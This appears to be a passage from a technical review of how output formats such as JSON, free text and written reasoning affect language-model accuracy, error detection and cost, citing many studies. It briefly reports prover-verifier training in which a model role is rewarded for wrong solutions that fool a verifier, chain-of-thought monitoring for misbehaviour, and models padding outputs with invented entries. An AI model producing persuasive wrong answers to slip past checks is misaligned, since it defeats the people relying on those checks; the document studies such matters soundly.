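A reader can also check whether the reasoning is correct, whereas a bare "during the summer" leaves only the answer to check. The reasoning in this example includes the claim that the Earth must be closest to the Sun in the hottest season. Anyone who knows that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons can reject that claim.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models detect errors and, unlike most such studies, included frontier models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were entirely correct, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but at least one false step. The labels came from physicists and from a debate between two models, and the lead author settled disagreements.

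Eight models then checked the solutions, seeing each question but no reference answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The checkers' average balanced accuracy was 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty solutions that a checker flagged and the share of sound solutions that it accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Fable 5 reached 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, but two of the weaker checkers scored below 0.53. When Yeadon and colleagues ranked the solutions by each checker's confidence that a solution contained an error, the AUROC was 0.901 for Fable 5, 0.816 for Gemini and at most 0.702 for the rest. On average, the checkers identified the first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

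So the written steps are useful mainly to a strong checker. Even then, it is unclear how much the steps help, because a strong model may detect an error by solving the problem itself, and no checker was given only the question and the final answer for comparison.

Telling the checkers the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy to 0.796, mostly because they could compare it with each solution's answer. They flagged far more of the solutions with wrong answers but showed no sign of improvement on the 24 that reached the right answer through a false step.

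Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers false reference answers. When the reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that the checkers flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no reference. Even for Fable 5, a strong checker, the share fell from 83% to 19%. When a false reference contradicted a sound solution, the checkers raised many new false alarms, 83% of which blamed a correct step within the reasoning. Two models can also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then hide it. A team that compares a solution with another model's answer should therefore have the checker judge the reasoning before it sees that answer.

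Checking steps also isn't the same as predicting whether the answer is wrong, because a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer. A perfect step checker would have flagged all 83 solutions with wrong answers, but also 24 (16%) of the 154 with right answers. In 22 of those 24, the false step didn't affect the main argument for the answer, for instance because the model corrected it later. A developer who only cares about the answer could ask the checker whether the error changes the answer.

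### Counting the errors that get through

Llama-3.1-8B makes about 192 errors per 1,000 MMLU questions without reasoning and 84 with it, based on accuracies from Cheng and colleagues. Suppose a detector catches 60% of the errors in direct answers but only 50% of those that follow reasoning (these rates are invented). It would miss 77 errors without reasoning and 42 with it. Using reasoning with no detector would let through 84 errors, only slightly more than the 77 missed when the detector checks direct answers.

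Llama's 91.6% is surprisingly high for a model of its size, and reasoning doesn't always reduce errors this much. The next table repeats the calculation with measured accuracies and AUROCs. The results are rough estimates, because turning each AUROC into a share of errors caught meant assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and that the detector flags 10% of the right answers. All figures are per 1,000 questions, first without reasoning and then with it.

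| Model, questions and detector | Errors | AUROC | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU, answer probability | 192 → 84 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 103 → 51 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500, agreement | 156 → 43 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 22 → 11 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro, agreement | 240 → 167 | 0.85 → 0.72 | 101 → 112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia, perplexity | 206 → 184 | 0.76 → 0.70 | 127 → 130 |

In the first two rows, reasoning removes more than half of the errors, which easily makes up for the weaker detector. In the last two rows, it removes fewer errors, and about as many go undetected as before. The small increases are well within the uncertainty of the estimate, but they show that a more accurate model doesn't always leave fewer undetected errors.

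Reasoning can add errors on some factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking led to more hallucinations in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer in Grok-3 mini. Cheng and colleagues found a more extreme case on TruthfulQA. A grading model judged 56% of the DeepSeek model's answers truthful without the step-by-step prompt, but only 21% with it. If a detector also gets weaker in such a case, errors become both more common and harder to detect.

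Reasoning also changes what a human reviewer sees. In the first row of the table, the detector flags about 170 of every 1,000 direct answers, and 89 of those are wrong. When the model reasons first, the detector flags about 125, and 33 of those are wrong. The reviewer has fewer answers to check, but about three in four flags are false alarms, up from about half, and each flagged answer comes with an argument that it is right.

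## What a format chosen for detectability costs

A team may suspect that it would catch more of its model's errors if the model answered in sentences or wrote out its reasoning instead of filling in a JSON object. That change could reduce accuracy or writing quality, use more computing, slow responses, require integration work, or take up more of readers' time. The effect on accuracy has the most evidence, and the change often improves it, because requiring JSON lowers accuracy on many models.

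### The format tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) was an early report that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the loss more broadly. It defines the format tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance in a required format.

They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones. The formats were JSON, XML (which puts each field between named tags), Markdown (light text markup) and LaTeX (typesetting code for scientific documents). The tasks were competition math, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For the first three tasks, each format had a reasoning field and an answer field, so the model could still reason before answering.

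For the open models, those three tasks give 144 combinations of model, task and format, with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4. Of the 72 drops, 40 were in math, 26 in logic puzzles and only 6 in science questions. But the science set has 198 questions and the other two have 500 each, so a drop of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant there.

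Asking for the format without constrained decoding lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by a further 1.6. Adding worked examples or a description of the schema to the prompt left most of the loss in place. The table gives each model's average over the three tasks and the four formats.

| Model | Accuracy, free answers (%) | Change when the prompt requests a format | Change when the decoder also enforces it |
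|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

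The last three models, which are newer than GPT-5 nano, showed no average loss when the prompt merely requested the format. GPT-5.4 nano also handled enforced JSON well, but enforced XML lowered its math accuracy by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These outputs were valid XML, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them.

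The change in accuracy understates how much a format changes a model's answers. When the prompt requested a format, the open models missed about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. That is roughly 15 of every 100 questions, but average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so about 11 must have gone from wrong to right. Some answers would probably have changed if the models had answered again in the same format. Even so, the errors in JSON will differ noticeably from the free-text errors a detector was tested on.

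Formatted outputs were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed the most. This suggests that the format often cuts the reasoning short, which also leaves less text for a detector to analyze. JSON may also reduce the variety of answers. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, the average surprisal of the models' answers, a measure of how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits when the prompt asked for a serialization format instead of prose. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually, all toward the most common answer.

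For a small open model, free text can be both more accurate and easier to check. Lee and colleagues did not test any error detectors, though, so the claim that it is easier to check is an inference.

### Light schemas and heavy ones

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that a format does harm only when the model has little capacity to spare. Fan gave four closed models 100 hard competition math problems. A light JSON schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. A heavy one also required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, possible pitfalls, a check of every step and an alternative method.

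| Model | Free reasoning (%) | Light schema (%) | Heavy schema (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 36.3 |

The light schema barely reduced accuracy, but the heavy one lowered it by 14 to 31 points in three of the four models. Most of Haiku's loss occurred because its responses ran out of tokens. With the heavy schema, 49% of them hit the limit of 2,048. In a separate set of runs, raising the limit to 8,192 increased Haiku's accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% for free reasoning. Fan counts running out of tokens as one kind of limited capacity, but a developer can fix it by changing a setting.

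Token limits can distort any comparison between a short format and a long one. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school math, changing only the limit. Accuracy rose from 51.6% at 256 tokens to 93.2% at 1,024.

GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation, because it lost 28 points in the main experiment without hitting the limit. Fan also asked it for the same detailed content in ordinary prose. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 53.7% with the prose version and to 34.3% with JSON. So about 9 points of the loss came from the extra demands and 19 from meeting them in JSON.

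The heavy-schema result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan repeated the test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. That may be right, but anyone using the model at the time would still have lost accuracy by choosing the heavy schema. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, scored 96.2% on 133 problems from a harder math competition when it reasoned freely and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could be chance.

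A causal analysis that Fan cites seems to contradict the format tax altogether. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML (another data format), and reports no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted once at the 5% significance level and once at the 10% level. Format had a significant effect in two pairs at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three pairs at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about two. One of those three effects was a gain.

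But a significance test can miss a real effect when the sample is small. On a set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% in plain text to 33% in JSON, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Yuan and colleagues also used one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and GPT-4o's score did not drop with Fan's light schema either. Yuan and colleagues found more effects on small models, in 7 of 24 cases, and none on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Together, the evidence suggests that a light schema lowers scores only slightly for recent closed models and by several points for many small open models, while a heavy schema can lower scores substantially even for a closed model.

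Researchers still disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it makes a model's answers worse. Verma's book has a chapter called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", but Lee and colleagues concluded the opposite. Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks. A developer can settle the question for one model by comparing its answers to the same questions with no required format, with the format requested but not enforced, and with the format enforced.

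The choice among structured formats also matters. *Lost in Formatting* (2026), a study of extracting information from text, found that changing only the output format sometimes shifted F1 by more than 40%, and that no format was best throughout. F1 combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its reported items that are correct.

### Asking for evidence

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a large gain from JSON. Models were given planning problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group whose preferences were partly unknown, and had to decide whether to act, ask a question, or propose relaxing a constraint. With an explicit JSON requirement, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 76.67% to 98.33%.

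That score is the share of 540 matched pairs of problems in which the model made the right decision on both problems. In one problem of each pair the model should act, and in the other it should ask or propose a change. The score is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a single mistake fails the whole pair.

JSON syntax probably doesn't explain the gain either. Programs could already read Astra's responses under the original prompts, some of which asked for structured output. The new requirement also spelled out which decisions the model could choose and what each had to include. For example, a proposal to relax a constraint had to name both the change and the action it would make possible. Describing the required content clearly in plain language might have helped just as much.

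A second experiment is more useful for error detection because it added a request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows the share of the 1,080 pairs in which both decisions were right.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Explicit JSON (%) | Explicit JSON and evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7 | 89.2 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1 | 81.7 | 88.7 |
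| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 91.6 | 94.0 |

Asking for evidence gives a checker something to verify, and here it also made frontier models' decisions more accurate. The gains were uneven. Explicit JSON made Astra slightly worse at problems about constraints, and adding the request for evidence then made it better at them.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

A team that needs JSON can let the model answer freely and then have it convert the answer in a second call. Lee and colleagues compared this with answering directly in the required format, across 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Adding the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Switching on the model's hidden reasoning, which needs no second call, gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but lowered accuracy in 11 combinations.

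Fan got a similar result within a single response by telling the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then write the JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

This arrangement is attractive for error detection because the detector can work on the free answer while the software receives JSON. But the second pass may change the answer. In 15 of 18 combinations of open model and task, accuracy was higher after the second pass than for the free answers, by up to 8 points. Undoing the format tax can't explain this gain, because the free answers weren't subject to it. Either the model sometimes corrected its answer while converting it, or the grader could read the converted answers more reliably.

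If conversion changes the answer, a suspicion score computed on the original doesn't apply to the version the software receives. The program should compare the answers in the two versions and treat any difference as a warning. This also catches conversions that make a right answer wrong.

### Writing quality

Formats can also make writing worse. Lee and colleagues had five models write documents directly in LaTeX and used GPT-5.2 to score their quality. Without hidden reasoning, scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. Scores were similar after the researchers stripped out the markup, so the markup's appearance doesn't explain the drop.

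Writing freely and converting afterwards cut the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points. Hidden reasoning did not close the gap, and widened it for some models. Few teams would choose LaTeX to catch errors, so the loss mainly affects those who need LaTeX for other reasons. We can't tell from these figures whether asking for evidence or for separately checkable claims would make prose worse to read.

### Computing and delay

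Sampling an answer k times uses about k times as many tokens as generating it once, so the total depends on the answer's length. The example below assumes 5 tokens for a label and 750 for a reasoned answer, which is close to the 752 that GPT-4o-mini used on Fan's math problems. For the second pass, the example uses Lee and colleagues' estimate that a second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens.

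| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 5 |
| Ten labels | 10 | 50 |
| One reasoned answer | 1 | 750 |
| One reasoned answer, then reformatted | 2 | about 1,500 |
| Ten reasoned answers | 10 | 7,500 |

Ten labels take far fewer tokens than one reasoned answer, so the output from repeated sampling is expensive only when the answers are long. The table leaves out the cost of processing the prompt. If each question comes with a long document, ten calls may mean paying to process it ten times, unless the provider stores the result from the first call.

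Delay isn't always proportional to cost. In the pizza-ordering experiment, delay grew linearly with the number of output tokens. But ten samples can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, while a second pass can't start until the first has finished. Reading token probabilities or applying a probe adds very little cost or delay.

Saving tokens can also be a false economy. On GPT-4o-mini, Fan compared free reasoning with three ways of getting structured output:

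| Response format | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60 | 752 | about 1,250 |
| JSON mode, no set schema | 51 | 436 | about 850 |
| Heavy JSON schema | 34 | 852 | about 2,500 |
| Forced tool call | 10 | 328 | about 3,300 |

The forced tool call gave the shortest answers but used by far the most tokens per correct answer, because the model filled in the parameters without reasoning first. JSON mode used the fewest tokens per correct answer, but it made 49 errors on 100 problems compared with 40. The difference was not statistically significant, but each error may matter far more to the user than 300 tokens.

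### Fitting the answer into other software

Free text shifts work from the model to the program that receives its answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* describes complex code written to extract answers from free text, which broke when the researchers switched to a model that wrote its answers differently. They often resorted to JSON for this reason, even though their study is about its drawbacks.

Verma applied three extraction rules to the same responses to grade-school math problems and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. If a product used the worst of these rules, more than a third of its users could receive a wrong number even though the model had written the right one. An error detector that scored the model's own text couldn't be expected to catch these errors, because that text contains the right answer.

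Asking for JSON doesn't completely remove the problem. In one test by Li and colleagues, 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first responses failed because the model put the JSON inside a Markdown code block, which the receiving program did not accept, though a line of code could have removed the wrapping.

When an answer doesn't match the required format, the program usually asks again, which also uses tokens. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, had 21 models produce four kinds of business record, with up to three repair attempts. The four records took about 8,100 tokens on average with plain JSON and 5,800 with constrained decoding. Two-thirds of the difference came from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which used 37,705 tokens with plain JSON and failed every time.

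Constrained decoding had the opposite effect on Hermes-4-405B, lowering the share of records the model got right on the first attempt from 92.5% to 35%. Repairs raised that share to 100%, but token use rose by almost half. The repairs relied on comparing each record with a known correct version, which a deployed system doesn't have, so in production many of those first attempts would have been silent errors.

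### Answers that people can check

A reviewer's time is often the most expensive part of error detection. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was right. In the earlier example with reasoning, the detector flagged roughly 125 of every 1,000 answers. Checking those 125 at 45 seconds each would take about an hour and a half.

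The reviewers in this experiment were good at judging solutions from a model that had learned from human-written math. OpenAI's researchers then trained the model further, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The reviewers became slower and less accurate at judging them.

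To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was right. The larger model earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a second role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After several rounds, reviewers could judge the helpful role's solutions as well as the original model's.

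*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models, much as a second pass does for JSON. The solver learned to get the right answer, and the translator learned to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. With Llama-2-7B, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translator's rewritten solutions were right for 56.9%. A single model trained for both goals got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee say that part of this gap may arise because the single model had no chance to reason before writing the checkable version.

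The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong, but training rewarded it for convincing the verifier only when the answer was right. Otherwise it could have learned to make mistakes more persuasive. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The legibility tax is directly relevant to ordinary errors, because the reviewers' task was to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it results from training, so it may not arise when a developer only asks an existing model for numbered steps. The evidence also comes from easy math problems and older models.

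OpenAI's work on chain-of-thought monitorability describes a related tradeoff between models, which it calls the monitorability tax. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning lets a monitor predict more about its behavior, but it needs more computing. That work mainly concerns misbehavior, and the tradeoff is less relevant to ordinary errors. A model that takes a shortcut may mention it while reasoning, but a model with a false belief has no shortcut to mention and may just repeat the belief at greater length.

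Shortening a model's reasoning saves money but can make that reasoning harder to check. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4, based on whether it included everything needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that made the model's output more predictable, recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition math, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

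These ratings measure how complete and readable the reasoning is. A wrong solution with every step written out could score 4. A team that shortens its model's reasoning therefore can't tell from the ratings how many more errors it will miss. To find out, it would have to run its own error detector on the shorter reasoning.

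## Choosing a response format

The best format depends on how serious each kind of error is and which detectors are available to the developer, who should determine both before comparing formats.

### The order of decisions

1. List the errors that matter and put a price on each, in money, minutes or any other common unit. A silent error might mean a wrong delivery, a visible failure a repeated question, and a false alarm two minutes of a reviewer's time. Inventing a value and omitting a real one need separate prices.

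2. List the available signals. Can the system afford several calls per answer? Does the provider return token probabilities? Does the team have the model's weights, and so its hidden states? A signal that costs nothing is worth testing, but it may work on only one kind of task. On Apple's on-device model, Pandey and colleagues found that response length had an AUROC of 0.680 on math word problems and 0.513 on factual questions.

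3. Shortlist the formats that the user or the software can accept, and remove any requirement that a truthful answer can't meet. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open models to list items from documents that held fewer items than the schema's minimum. Showing the minimum, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. One model, told to find at least three requests in an email that made only one, included the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

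4. Test the shortlisted formats on the same questions, with the crossed protocol described earlier. Include some questions that the input can't answer.

5. Compute the expected loss for each format, per 1,000 answers:

loss = missed errors × cost of a silent error + flagged answers × cost of a review + visible failures × cost of a failure + running costs

6. Set the alarm threshold. If a reviewer always fixes a flagged error, a flag pays off when the probability of error is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a silent error. If a silent error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should flag every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This rule needs calibrated scores. With uncalibrated ones, the team can try several thresholds on graded answers and keep the one with the lowest loss.

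7. Retest after any change to the prompt, schema or model. Results from one model may not hold for the next. Singh and colleagues found that schema constraints raised the share of valid JSON for two Gemini models and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.4.

### A break-even for pizza orders

The pizza-ordering experiment gives enough figures to work through the fifth step without a detector. With the dataset's native brackets, Qwen made silent errors on 10.3% of orders and failed visibly on 3.9%. With the terse symbols, it made silent errors on 8.3% and failed visibly on 12.1%, and its accuracy was 79.7% instead of 85.8%. Let a visible failure cost 1 and a silent error cost r. The loss per 100 orders is then

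brackets: 10.3r + 3.9

symbols: 8.3r + 12.1

The symbols are less accurate than the brackets, but they cost less when 2.0r is greater than 8.2, which means a silent error must cost more than about 4.1 times as much as a visible failure. If a wrong pizza costs the shop $15 and asking a customer to repeat an order costs $1, the shop should choose the symbols.

However, the 2.0-point difference in silent errors is not statistically secure. Ahmed and colleagues report no direct test of it. Across the five training runs, the standard deviation was 0.8 points with brackets and 2.3 with symbols, which gives a rough 95% interval of −0.8 to 4.8 points for the difference. The break-even also moves a lot with the size of the training pool:

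| Training pool | Silent errors, brackets / symbols (%) | Visible failures, brackets / symbols (%) | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.0 / 10.5 | 3.3 / 12.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 / 8.6 | 4.4 / 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 / 8.9 | 4.2 / 9.1 | about 16 |
| 1 million | 10.1 / 8.1 | 3.3 / 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 million | 10.3 / 8.3 | 3.9 / 12.1 | 4.1 |

The symbols had fewer silent errors in all five rows, and in all five for the other model, LFM2. These ten comparisons share the same test orders, so they are not independent, but the direction of the difference is probably right. Its size is much less certain, and a shop that puts r at 5 shouldn't rely on the 4.1 figure.

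The shop can avoid this choice if its software accepts plain words. With plain words, Qwen made silent errors on 4.5% of orders and failed visibly on 8.0%, and both rates are lower than with the symbols. Plain words are also better than the brackets if a silent error does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a visible failure. The silent error rate was 5.8 points lower with words than with brackets, and the 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.4 points excludes zero.

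A visible failure does little harm only if the next attempt is reliable. Many software libraries respond to an invalid output by sending the model the validation error and asking again. When Barali and Paudel did this, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, because the model met the minimum by adding false entries. The same thing could happen with pizza orders. If about 24% of visible failures became silent errors on the second attempt, the symbols would lead to as many undetected wrong orders as the brackets, and no value of r would justify using the symbols.

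The same calculation applies to constrained decoding. On open models, Lee and colleagues found that it raised the share of outputs in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The study doesn't report whether wrong answers are equally common among outputs that follow the format and outputs that don't. If they are, silent errors would rise from about 24% to 41% of all outputs, and visible failures would fall from 44% to 8%. In that case, enforcing the format is worthwhile only if a silent error is less than about twice as harmful as a visible failure.

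A detector can also reverse which format lets fewer wrong orders through. If it caught 50% of the silent errors made with brackets but only 30% of those made with symbols (invented figures), 5.2% of orders would go through wrong with brackets and 5.8% with symbols. Brackets would then be better on every measure except possibly the number of false alarms.

### Which detectors suit which formats

The table gives the evidence for each combination of format and detector. The numbers are AUROCs unless labeled otherwise. They come from different models and questions, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that row's format is better.

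| Response format | Sampling | Token probabilities | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.71 on audio questions. Ding found agreement less informative than on open math questions. | 0.74 on the same audio questions. | 0.67 on ten-option questions. A probe added 0.03 to 0.04 to other signals on cybersecurity questions. |
| Phrase | 0.79 on trivia (Gabriel and Wang). | 0.82 on the same trivia, from the first token with content. | 0.70 to 0.81 on questions about a passage (Miftakhova and Zaytsev). |
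| Sentence or longer text | 0.71 to 0.72 on long factual answers. | 0.71 to 0.74 on the same answers. Predictable words dilute the score. | 0.85 to 0.87 on the same answers, scoring every token. |
| JSON or tool call | 0.74 on invoice fields (Kumar). No comparison with prose. | 0.71 on the same fields, and 0.88 on shirt numbers without the mask. No comparison with prose. | Above 0.80 on tool calls for most models (Yeats and colleagues). No comparison with prose. |
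| Reasoning, then answer | Weaker on two of three question sets with Qwen3-8B, about the same on the third (Althoubi). | Cheng and colleagues found a drop in two-thirds of settings for perplexity. | Slightly better on average after retraining, 0.78 to 0.81 (Vaddi and Vaddi). |

Only the last row comes from experiments that used the same questions with and without the format. The audio study compared labels with open answers on mostly the same questions, but it didn't test probes. The JSON row has the largest gap in evidence, because none of its studies had models give the same answers in prose.

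Labels also carry a risk that an average can hide. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many instruction-tuned models put almost all of their probability on a single label. Their scores were then nearly the same for every question, which gives a detector little basis for ranking the answers.

The detector that works best on short answers may not work best on answers that follow written reasoning. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that token entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy on short trivia answers, with AUROCs of 0.94 against 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 against 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B. On math solutions with written reasoning, semantic entropy did better, with 0.85 against 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 against 0.69 for the larger one. The tests differed in subject as well as format,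 but one would expect this reversal if reasoning makes a model commit to an answer before writing it.

Measuring a model's confidence from its final answer alone may make calibration worse. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on hard arithmetic problems, where it was right 35% of the time. The calibration error was 0.46 when they averaged token probabilities over the whole response and 0.62 when they averaged over the answer alone.

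Asking for short phrases doesn't reliably make errors easier to detect either. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, examples of short answers improved detection only on questions whose answers the model could copy from a passage. On those questions, the examples made the outputs more uniform.

### Combining free text with a fixed format

A product can use one format for error detection and another for output. With the second pass described in the previous section, the detector can score the free-text answer before another call converts it to JSON. The system can save money by converting only the answers that pass. The conversion prompt should tell the model to copy the answer and not solve the problem again, and any mismatch between the two versions should count as a visible failure. No study seems to have measured error detection across this whole process.

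An object with many fields needs a stricter check. The program should be able to trace each value to a statement in the free text, and should leave a field empty if the text has nothing for it. Checking only that a value appears in the source document isn't enough, because about half of the padding that Barali and Paudel found passed such a check, including "Thanks, Alan", which was in the source email.

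A team without access to its model's hidden states could use an open model as the checker. The Yes/No check from Jang and colleagues also seems to work on another model's answers. A probe built on the checker's own answers came within 0.009 AUROC of one built for the other model's answers to the same questions. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well a small checker would judge a frontier model's answers.

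### Adding an "unknown" value

An "unknown" value is the easiest addition to a schema. Usman suggests an automatic check that flags every required field with a fixed list of values and no way to decline. Such a check would have caught the fields where GPT-5.5 invented a customer's mood. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined without being offered the option, by returning a JSON object of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer could add an object like this to the schema so that the receiving program can handle it.

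Offering the option doesn't ensure that a model will use it properly. In Usman's constrained-decoding tests, five open models never used it for an invented reaction but did use it 12 times to describe how controversial the post was. Barali and Paudel found that when the decoder enforced a minimum number of entries, allowing "N/A" lowered the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Telling the models that fewer items were fine, without enforcing the minimum, removed the padding effect on average but made them miss more real items.

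### Asking for an uncertainty marker

A format can also ask the model to express doubt as it reasons, such as by giving a confidence score after each step. Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, using math problems and four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. At the step where a model made its first error, it still reported an average confidence of 95% to almost 100% that everything so far was correct. The scores barely separated wrong steps from right ones, with AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.561.

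The models did respond to doubt from outside. When Theron replaced the confidence score at a wrong step with 10%, they corrected the error 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the score was 95%. But the same change at a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points. A system that makes a model reconsider whenever a detector flags a step therefore needs a detector with few false alarms.

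Training can make a marker much more useful. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write an uncertainty marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The −2 penalty discourages unmarked errors, and the smaller reward for marked right answers discourages the model from marking everything.

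The table is based on their averages over six sets of factual questions:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all responses | 18% | 29% |
| Wrong answers without a marker, as a share of all responses | 44% | 13% |
| Right answers that carried a marker, as a share of right answers | 3% | 36% |

Training removed most of the unmarked errors, but about one response in eight was still wrong and unmarked, and more than a third of the right answers now carried a warning. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from the model following the format better. Before training, only 59% of responses included the final answer line that the grader read, compared with almost all afterwards.

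Guo and colleagues also used the marker to decide when to look up more information, with a probe making the final decision. They report that this triggered a lookup for 88.2% of wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training. The 88.2% is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, in which about 499 of the 653 wrong answers carried a marker. If only marked responses can trigger a lookup, at most 76% of the wrong answers could have done so.

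An ordinary probe may do almost as well without this training. In a separate comparison by Guo and colleagues, a probe on the untrained model caught 86% of wrong answers and flagged about 28% of right ones, while the trained marker caught 88% and flagged about 25%. But anyone who can read the output can use the marker, and the trained model made fewer errors than the untrained one.

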